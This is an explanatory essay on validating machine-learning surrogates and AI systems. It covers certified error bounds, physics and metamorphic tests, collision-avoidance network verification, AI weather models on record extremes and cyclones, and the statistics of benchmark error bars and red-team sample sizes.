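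Certifying the Poisson residual took 45 minutes. A conventional solver could compute that solution, with an error estimate, in well under a second. So the certification shows what can be proved, but few engineers would use it for such a simple problem.

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, extended the approach to networks that take a whole function as input, which are more like the surrogates engineers use. Their bounds, too, hold at every point of the domain, not only on the network's grid. The following results are for root-mean-square error.

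| Equation | Certified bound | Actual error | Bound divided by error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.0080 | 0.0023 | 3.4 | 29 s |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.048 | 0.0021 | 23 | 533 s |
| Burgers (a simple model of viscous flow) | 1.02 | 0.0024 | 430 | 378 s |
| Helmholtz, near resonance | 5.88 | 0.00028 | 21,000 | 38 s |

The first row multiplies the certified residual of 0.055 by the rod's factor of 1/π², which gives 0.0056, and the boundary error adds 0.0024. The last row is a real case of the shaken string. Hsiang and colleagues set k² 0.02 below a resonant value, so the stability constant is 1/0.02 = 50, and a residual of 0.118 gives a bound of 5.88. They had calculated the residual very precisely, but the bound is loose because it has to allow for an error in the resonant shape, and this network's error was mostly in other shapes.

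Each certificate in the table covers one input, so a new input needs a new certificate. A surrogate that makes predictions in milliseconds loses its speed advantage if each one takes minutes to certify. Certification seems more practical for a few important predictions, such as those for the final design, than for the thousands made during optimisation.

For chaotic systems the bounds become useless, because small errors grow exponentially. Hsiang and colleagues tested a network on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Their stability estimate multiplies any initial error by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, within eight steps. The residual still revealed the network's failure, staying below 10 for those eight steps and then jumping to around 100,000 by the eleventh.

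They also ran their method on a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. In 3.6 hours they proved that its six-hour forecast for one July afternoon did not exceed 47.24°C anywhere in California. This shows that the method can handle a large network, but the proof limits only the forecast temperature, not the actual one. The model learned from past weather data and has no simple governing equation to check against, so they had no residual from which to calculate an error bound.

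### Conformal prediction on residuals

Conformal prediction normally needs calibration cases with known answers. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, remove this requirement by using the residual in place of the error, since the true solution is already known to have a residual of zero.

The engineer runs the surrogate on, say, 100 starting conditions and sets the threshold q as before, but using the sizes of the residuals. If a new starting condition is exchangeable with these, its residual will be at most q with a probability of at least 90%. Calibration needs no simulator runs, so it takes much less computation. The difference formula can be fairly coarse, because the engineer applies the same formula to the calibration cases and the new one.

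Gopakumar and colleagues use this in two ways. They can set a separate threshold for each point in space and time, which shows where in a simulation a prediction is least consistent with the physics. Or they can set one band for the whole simulation, reject any prediction that leaves it, and send that case to the solver. They tried the method on waves, fluid flow and the plasma in fusion reactors. In the wave example, the prediction looked accurate, but the residual showed noise in regions where the field should have been zero.

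However, the coverage applies to the residual, not the solution. Suppose q is 0.01, the surrogate satisfies the boundary conditions, and the engineer has measured the residual over the whole domain. Then 90% of predictions for the rod will have an error of at most 0.001. For the string near resonance, the same q and coverage allow errors of up to 1. Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to convert their bounds into bounds on physical quantities.

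The threshold also depends on the surrogate's usual performance. About 90% of predictions pass and 10% fail whether the surrogate is excellent or badly trained, because a badly trained one gets a larger q. The engineer therefore has to look at the size of q as well as the coverage. If conditions change, exchangeability fails as it does for ordinary conformal prediction, although recalibrating is easier because it needs only new inputs.

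### Conservation and symmetry

Sometimes engineers can't compute a full residual, perhaps because the surrogate predicts only some of the equation's variables. They may still know conditions that every correct solution must meet, such as that total mass stays constant or that the wind and pressure in a hurricane roughly balance. A clear violation proves that something is wrong, but many wrong solutions also meet these conditions.

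Suppose a pulse of dye one metre long drifts down a channel at 2 metres per second, and a surrogate predicts 2.2. After 10 seconds, the true pulse has travelled 20 metres and the predicted one 22, so they no longer overlap. The predicted pulse still has the right shape and height, and it contains the right amount of dye, so the surrogate passes a conservation check. It also passes a symmetry check, because releasing the dye 5 metres further along moves the prediction by 5 metres. It would pass both checks at any predicted speed, including zero.

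A residual would expose this mistake. The concentration u obeys ∂u/∂t + 2 ∂u/∂x = 0, and substituting the surrogate's prediction v into the left side gives −0.2 ∂v/∂x instead of zero. The residual can catch the error because, unlike the conservation check, it uses the speed of the water. An engineer who doesn't know that speed can't compute the residual.

Passing a physics check is even weaker evidence when the network is designed to always pass. For example, developers can design a network so that its output always conserves mass. A conservation check on such a network may find a bug in the code, but it can't show whether the network learned the right flow.

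### Metamorphic tests

Symmetry checks are examples of *metamorphic tests*, which compare a surrogate's outputs for two related inputs. If an engineer reflects a symmetric channel top to bottom, the predicted flow should be reflected too. The engineer can run this check without knowing the correct flow, but must know that the symmetry holds for this channel.

*Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) admits a test only if it meets four conditions. The test must have a basis in the physics or the software, its preconditions must hold, the boundaries must still make sense after the test changes the input, and the tolerance must be larger than the measurement error. The paper applies these conditions to six trained versions of a network that predicts the flow past a cylinder.

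The cylinder in the benchmark's channel was 7.2 millimetres off-centre, and some points of the reflected mesh landed about one cell edge away from any original point, so exact mirror symmetry did not apply. Li and colleagues still ran an approximate version of the symmetry check as a stress test, and the networks failed all 180 times. Taken alone, these failures could have been caused by the mesh.

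They then built a perfectly symmetric channel, where the test was valid, and the networks failed all 18 times. These failures show that the networks had not learned the symmetry. But the symmetric channel contained no cylinder, so it was unlike anything in the training data, and the size of the violation there may not be typical. In a pilot with one of the networks, the median error after one step was about 2%, while the median violation in the approximate mirror test was 74%.

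The conservation test had a different problem. The velocity field of an incompressible fluid should have zero divergence, which means that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it. But on this coarse mesh, even the reference simulation had noticeable divergence. Li and colleagues therefore postponed the absolute test and instead checked whether the surrogate's divergence was at most 1.5 times the simulation's. The surrogate passed all 162 times. This shows that its divergence was not much larger than the simulation's, but it doesn't show that the surrogate conserves mass.

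They rejected both cylinder tests for a second dataset, of air flowing at near-sonic speed around a wing section, because the tests would have penalized physically correct predictions. The air's density varied by a factor of about 2.25, so zero divergence would have been wrong, and the wing section met the air at an angle, which ruled out mirror symmetry.

A surrogate can also pass one kind of physics test and fail another. Li and colleagues trained six neural operators on two simpler equations, for heat flow and viscous flow, in domains that wrap around at the edges. The networks passed all 24 tests in which the starting condition was shifted sideways, but failed all 24 tests of conservation.

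To see what such tests miss, Li and colleagues put ten deliberate faults into the cylinder surrogate's software. Three tests (mirror symmetry, relative conservation and renumbering the mesh points) together caught five. They missed the fault that multiplied the output by a constant, at every value tried from 1.1 to 4, and the one that set the vertical velocity to zero everywhere. Reflection reverses the vertical velocity, but zero stays zero, so the faulty output is still symmetric. These tests will miss any fault that respects the same symmetries they do, however many cases they are run on. An engineer would need a different kind of test, such as comparing the total flow through the channel with the known inflow.

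(The counts of 180, 162 and 18 are also less impressive than they look. They come from six similar networks and from consecutive moments in the same few simulations, so the results are far from independent.)

### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Sometimes engineers can state exactly what a network must do and prove that it does so for every input in some range. Researchers have studied this most closely for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), an alternative design replaces the table with 45 neural networks that need about 3 megabytes. The networks are learned surrogates, with the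 table as their reference model.

Each network takes five numbers that describe the distance between the aircraft, their relative directions and their speeds. It recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

The networks have 300 hidden units each, which is small enough for exact proofs. Each unit either passes on its input unchanged or outputs zero. Once a solver has fixed which units are active, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can search for an input that violates the required property. There are far too many combinations of active units to try one by one, but solvers can rule out large groups of them together. If no combination allows a violation, the property holds for every input in the range, including untested ones.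 *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) used a solver called Reluplex to prove safety in 177 regions of the input space. The proofs ruled out all wrong advice in 125 of these regions, but only particular kinds in the other 52.

This is much stronger than a test score, but it concerns a single run of the network. One of the original properties requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A system that alternated every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn would always satisfy this property, but its aircraft would fly almost straight at the other one. To prove that the aircraft don't collide, engineers must also model how the aircraft move and how the advice changes from one second to the next.

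Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They calculated which situations could have led there one second earlier, given the networks' advice, and repeated the step. If the chain reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, the system can go from a safe start to a near-collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which made the number of cases finite and let them run the networks on every one.

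The analysis assumed conditions that favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, near-collisions occurred in the rounded system, and a finer grid revealed cases in which the original networks also failed. The proofs about single runs were correct, but they did not establish that the system avoids collisions.

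Engineers can sometimes prove safety for the complete system. Bak and Tran did so for the rounded version by setting stricter limits on the speed of the aircraft carrying it. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of the real ones. These proofs still depend on their models of how aircraft move. Bak and Tran point out that a real system would also have to cope with noisy sensors, slow pilots and other aircraft that turn.

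## How do surrogates perform outside their training data?

Uncertainty estimates, limits on inputs and physics checks are ways to judge a prediction without knowing the right answer. To measure performance beyond the training data, researchers withhold some conditions from training and then test the surrogate on them. The results vary widely. Wade and Teferra's networks made large errors on some extrapolated cases, while Sharpe and colleagues left entire families of shapes out of training with almost no effect.

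### Neural solvers beyond their range

A small step outside the training range can even make predictions better. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) studied flexible robot arms that bend along their whole length when tendons pull on them. They trained four neural operators on 80,000 simulations to predict an arm's shape from its design and the tension in its tendons. They then tested designs in which every parameter was above its training range, with 1,000 designs in each of four bands reaching up to 20% beyond that range.

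Inside the training range, the networks were about 90% accurate, where accuracy is 100% minus the relative error. In the first band, up to 5% outside the range, accuracy rose to as much as 97%. Frieden and colleagues explain that larger parameter values can make the arm stiffer, so it moves less and its shape is easier to predict. Bending stiffness grows with the fourth power of the radius, so an arm at the top of the radius range is about five times as stiff as one in the middle. All the test designs were in this corner of the design space, and thinner, softer arms might well have given the opposite result.

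Further out, the errors grew. At 20% beyond the range, the network that had been most accurate inside it became the least accurate, and a simpler version of the same network became the most accurate. A developer who had chosen between them on ordinary test data would have picked the wrong one for use outside the range.

Most general theoretical guarantees for extrapolation bound a surrogate's error in new conditions by its error in the old ones plus a term for how different the conditions are. More training data shrinks only the error in the old conditions. But in *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) show examples, including a formula for the weight of a wing and a fluid-flow problem, in which the error outside the training distribution also falls as the data grow, though more slowly than the error inside. They prove that the error outside falls in this way for a class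 of very smooth functions with many inputs, provided the function is even smoother in most of those inputs.

Smoothness in a single input isn't enough to keep a surrogate's error small outside its training range. Suppose the error is a polynomial of degree 10 that never exceeds 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1. It can be as large as 0.012 at 1.05 and 0.25 at 1.2, and tests inside the range wouldn't detect this growth. Adcock and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the real function staying smooth beyond the data. If the flow over a wing separates just outside the training range, that condition probably fails, and engineers won't be able to tell from the training data.

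### Hiding the strongest storms from a weather model

The largest tests of extrapolation come from weather forecasting. An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and repeats the step to forecast several days ahead. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. AI models now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on average, with far less computation. Their performance on weather more extreme than any in their training data is harder to judge.

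Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that is relatively cheap to train, and prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

| Training set | What the team removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with a tropical sea-level pressure below 988 hPa, roughly those with a Category 3–5 cyclone (25% of the data) |
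| Random | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

They trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. For each storm, every network made 51 forecasts from slightly different initial conditions.

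Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is a typical case. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. The networks trained on the full and random training sets forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for the full five days.

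The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started before the storm became strong, these networks had some skill for a day, and then the predicted intensification slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the edge of their training data. When the storm was already stronger than that at the start, they predicted it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable.

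Nothing in the output indicated a problem, because the forecasts showed a plausible Category 3 storm in place of a devastating Category 5 one. For Lee, all five networks gave this result from all 51 starting points, so a forecaster could not have spotted the error from the spread of the ensemble. Ordinary test scores did not reveal it either. The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1–2 storms and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

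A range check on pressure would also have missed the problem, because the reduced training set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. The relation between pressure and wind also differs, and the networks could not transfer what they had learned from those storms to tropical cyclones.

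The networks transferred some of what they learned about strong cyclones between oceans. Those trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast intensification for every Category 5 storm tested there, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better in that ocean than networks trained without strong cyclones from anywhere. So a model can have some skill at forecasting storms stronger than any in its training data for a region, as long as that data includes the same physics elsewhere.

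Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. A few kilometres up, the wind V at a distance r from the centre of a cyclone should approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f represents the Earth's rotation. With a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, and f = 0.00005 per second, the surface should rise by about 5.4 metres for each kilometre further out.

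The ERA5 storms satisfied this balance. Forecasts from both the full networks and the networks trained without strong cyclones violated it by similar amounts within about 200 kilometres of the centre. A forecaster who used the balance as a check would have rejected the useful forecasts along with the useless ones. The missing balance also probably didn't cause the failure, so adding it to the training might not help.

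The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in other AI weather models because they learn in the same way, but nobody has yet shown this by retraining a newer model.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Retraining a model takes a lot of computing, so most studies test existing models on extremes that happened after the training period. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) divides the world's land into cells about 28 kilometres across and collects every case in 2020 in which a cell broke its own 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for thousands of the heat records.

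Across all weather conditions, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if there were a soft cap on what they could predict.

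That pattern looks like a failure to extrapolate, but choosing cases by their outcome can produce it even with a perfect forecast. Suppose the temperature, measured from its usual value, is

Y = P + U,

where P is the part that a forecaster could predict from today's weather and U is the part that nobody could. Both are independent and have a standard normal distribution. The forecast with the smallest mean squared error is P. Now take only the days when Y turned out to be 4. P and U have the same distribution, so on average each contributed half, and the forecast was 2. In general, the perfect forecast falls short by half of any observed extreme, so its shortfall also grows in proportion to the extreme. On days when the forecast is 2, however, the outcome is 2 on average, so nobody who relies on the forecast is misled.

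This matters for the three AI models because developers train them to minimise squared error, which pushes them towards the average of all the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the result in *Beyond the record*. For any perfect forecast of the mean, choosing cases above a threshold produces a shortfall, and raising the threshold can't make it smaller. So the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found don't by themselves show that the models have a cap.

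But the selection effect doesn't explain why HRES did better. A single run of a perfect simulator would give P + U′, where U′ is a fresh random draw unrelated to U. On days when Y is 4, this run also averages 2, and its mean squared error is 5.5, compared with 4.5 for the forecast P. HRES might have contained information that the AI models lacked, or its forecasts might have been exaggerated. For example, a forecast of 2P has a mean squared error of only 2 on those days, although its error over all days is 2, compared with 1 for P.

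Zhang and colleagues tested for this problem. They selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast tuned for operational use had predicted a record. An exaggerated forecast does badly in such a test, because when 2P is 4, the outcome averages only 2. HRES still had smaller errors, though there were far fewer cases. They also compared each model's correctly predicted records with its false alarms across a range of warning thresholds, and HRES again did better than GraphCast. These checks are good evidence that HRES had an advantage over those models, at least when its own analysis of the weather serves as the truth.

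The experiment by Sun and colleagues avoids the objection. They too chose storms that had turned out extreme, so even a perfect mean forecast would have underpredicted their strength on average. But the full and random networks were tested on the same 20 storms, from the same starting points, as the networks trained without strong cyclones, so the selection effect applied equally to all of them. Although it may explain part of the mild underprediction by the full and random networks, it can't explain why the others did so much worse, because only the training data differed. The random set also rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause.

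### Scores that count false alarms

The selection effect disappears if the score includes every case. One such score is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a place breaks its heat record on 1% of days. One forecaster, with no information about particular days, always gives a probability of 1%, and another always gives 100%.

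| Forecast probability | Score on record days | Score on all days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.99 |

Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster looks perfect on record days and terrible overall. The Brier score is *proper*, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

To score how extreme the weather gets as well as whether it breaks a record, meteorologists use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

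∫ from t to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here t is the old record, y is the outcome and F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on how the forecast divides its probability below the record, but it still penalises any probability above the record when the record is not broken.

These scores suit ensembles, which give a range of outcomes. In October 2026 two groups used the scores to compare AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs, and both found the AI ensembles better on heat records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on temperatures over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext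 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better.

ECMWF's ensemble also missed many records completely. Between 39% and 45% of them were hotter than all 50 of its runs, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. Part of this gap comes from errors that are easy to correct. When Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics-based ensemble using its errors in 2018 and 2019, it missed only 9–16%. Its Brier score for records improved by 14%, which still left it behind both AI models. (The share of missed records is itself calculated only on days when a record occurred, so the Brier score is the safer comparison.)

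Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the heat, cold and wind of 2022. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Results for wind were weaker. At two days, three of the ensembles were 16–19% better, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. At ten days, for winds far beyond the old record, two of the other three were also worse, by about 5%.

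A better score on records doesn't always mean a better forecast when a record happens. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat at two days came from cases in which no record occurred, where it gave a lower probability to a record. When a record did occur, its forecasts were 3% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble when scored across the whole range of temperatures. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but a hospital preparing for a heatwave would also want to know about that 3%. For cold far beyond the old record, by contrast, all four AI ensembles had smaller losses than the physics-based ensemble on the events that occurred. However, only 203 cold events and 28 heat events went that far beyond the record.

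The single forecasts that Zhang and colleagues tested may also be more useful than they look. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's forecasts for 2020 into probabilities, using the outcomes that had followed similar forecasts from the same model. This removes systematic errors, such as a tendency to be too mild, so the comparison depends on whether higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time. The conversion used the same 2020 outcomes it was scored on, so these results show how much information the forecasts contain, and a forecaster probably could not use all of it in practice. The paper also describes a parallel study of 2022, in which HRES remained the most informative at short lead times.

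The successes on heat records are compatible with the failure on cyclones. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, so global training data can include it. A Category 5 cyclone was unlike anything in the reduced training set. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation, and suggest looking for those limits by retraining models without extreme events.

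### Cyclones in the newer models

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025. They scored each position forecast by the probability the ensemble had given to the storm's actual location. WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, and the operational GenCast did so for 78%.

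Both AI models, however, made the peak winds too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. A model can place a cyclone more accurately and still make its winds too weak, because large-scale winds steer the cyclone, and those are not rare in the training data. The weak winds may come partly from the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast had further training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses, but their storms were still closer in strength to those in ERA5 than to those in the analyses.

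Chalumeau and colleagues found that stronger winds went with lower pressures almost as closely in the forecasts (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84) as in the reference data (−0.88). This test is looser than the wind balance that Sun and colleagues used. It checks only whether storms with stronger winds also have lower pressures, so a model could pass it with every wind 20% too weak.

The study's results for rare storms are encouraging, but it doesn't repeat the earlier experiment, because the models' training data still included many strong cyclones. The result for storm positions also doesn't hold in every benchmark. In TCBench, another 2026 benchmark that Chalumeau and colleagues discuss, a US physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on storm tracks, though TCBench used different models, seasons and scores.

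### What the reference data can change

Zhang and colleagues mostly followed the common practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5, and scoring HRES against its own starting analyses. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against each of these two datasets. The table shows typical (root-mean-square) errors for forecasts made two days ahead, on the 2020 records identified from ERA5.

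| Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K |
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

Both columns use the same forecasts and events. For heat, HRES's error is 60% larger than GraphCast's when measured against ERA5 and 38% smaller when measured against the HRES analysis. For wind, HRES has the smaller error against both, so the evidence that it does better on the records that occurred is stronger for wind than for heat.

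ERA5 and the HRES analysis are both estimates of the real weather. HRES has a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres and ERA5 about 31, so they differ most over mountains and coasts. Each model tends to reproduce the features of the data it was trained on or started from. Wessel and colleagues found that the two datasets often differ even on whether a heat record occurred. In 2022 ERA5 had 622,799 record cases and the HRES analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

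Their own result partly depended on this choice. The AI ensembles clearly won when forecasts were scored against the HRES analysis, but the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead when ERA5 was the reference. Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was again ahead on records, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and GenCast was ahead by 7% and 16%. The stations are not a fully independent check, because both datasets use their readings, but they are closer to the real temperature than either dataset. This makes the case for the AI ensembles fairly strong for heat, though the evidence covers only one year.

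Even with good reference data, a global average error can hide a serious failure. Cyclones cover about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a surrogate's typical error were the same everywhere and then tripled inside cyclones, its global root-mean-square error would rise by only 2%. Sun and colleagues found the failure by scoring the strongest storms separately, and they could trace it to the training data because they had controlled which storms each network was trained on.

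## Do statistical guarantees carry over to tests of general AI systems?

Sun and colleagues knew which storms were missing from their networks' training data because they had removed them. People who test a language model rarely know what is missing from its training data, and they can't list everything its users will ask. But they do have scores on a sample of tasks, and sampling statistics apply to those scores just as they do to a surrogate's errors. The conclusions extend only to the population of tasks from which the sample was drawn.

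### Error bars, related questions and power

If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

A model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended reporting the standard error with every score, which few developers did at the time.

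The formula assumes independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for such clusters in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP was therefore only about as informative as a benchmark with one-ninth as many questions, all independent.

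Testers who compare two models also need to know how small a difference they can detect. If both models answer the same questions, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ω² / δ².

Here δ is the difference in average score, and ω² measures how much the difference between the models varies from question to question. The two constants give a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In Miller's example ω² is 1/9, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 970 questions. That figure assumes the tester knows each model's exact probability of getting each question right. If each model answers once and is marked 0 or 1, the variance in the example rises to 4/9 and the test needs almost 3,900 questions.

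Often a second language model, known as an AI judge, marks the answers, which adds another error. Suppose the wording of the judge's instructions shifts every score by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,000 questions and a score of 80%, a 95% interval that ignores this shift contains the right score only about 70% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the interval is narrower and contains it about 30% of the time, because extra questions don't reduce the judge's error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in real data: intervals contained the right value less often as the number of cases grew. In two applications, on safety and ideology, the naive standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

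An error bar can be calculated correctly but for the wrong quantity. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*. But the wider set still contains only questions like those in the benchmark, much as a surrogate's test score covers only cases like its training data.

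### No failures in a thousand tests

When testing for dangerous behaviour, testers often hope to see no failures. If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures at 95% confidence.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

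These figures assume that the tester notices every failure. If an AI judge catches only half of all failures and flags none in 1,000 tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites recent work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect judge for this purpose.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock examined the same problem for driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance. Some other goals Kalra and Paddock considered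 would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Language models are much quicker to test than cars. But miles on public roads at least resemble the driving the cars will do later, whereas a thousand prompts written by a tester may look nothing like what users type.

### What red-team tests can prove

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from such tests. There must be enough tests, the test inputs must represent those in deployment, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the prompts it passed.

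To see how many tests are enough, Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is p, or that it is half of p. Each clean test makes the higher rate a little less likely, and n clean tests multiply the odds on it by

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07, so even odds become a 7% probability. If p is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. The table shows how many clean tests different conclusions require.

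| Aim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds on the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divide them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Leave under a 5% chance that a model with rate p passes every test | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Most of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed are large enough to test for harms that occur in 1% of tests. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so all are far too small for harms that occur in 0.01% of tests. If a harm occurs in less than about 0.0014% of tests and a developer can run at most 100,000, a clean result can't halve the odds that the system has that harm.

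Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and p at 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This is correct but easy to misread, because in this case both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 tests, so one failure is fewer than expected. When p is 0.1%, a single failure points towards the higher rate and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

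Comparing two models takes more tests than checking one. If the harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the eight suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement, depending on the suite. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur assumed these harm rates instead of measuring them. The suites also measure different things (one tests whether models refuse harmless requests), so the figures reflect the suites' size rather than their quality.

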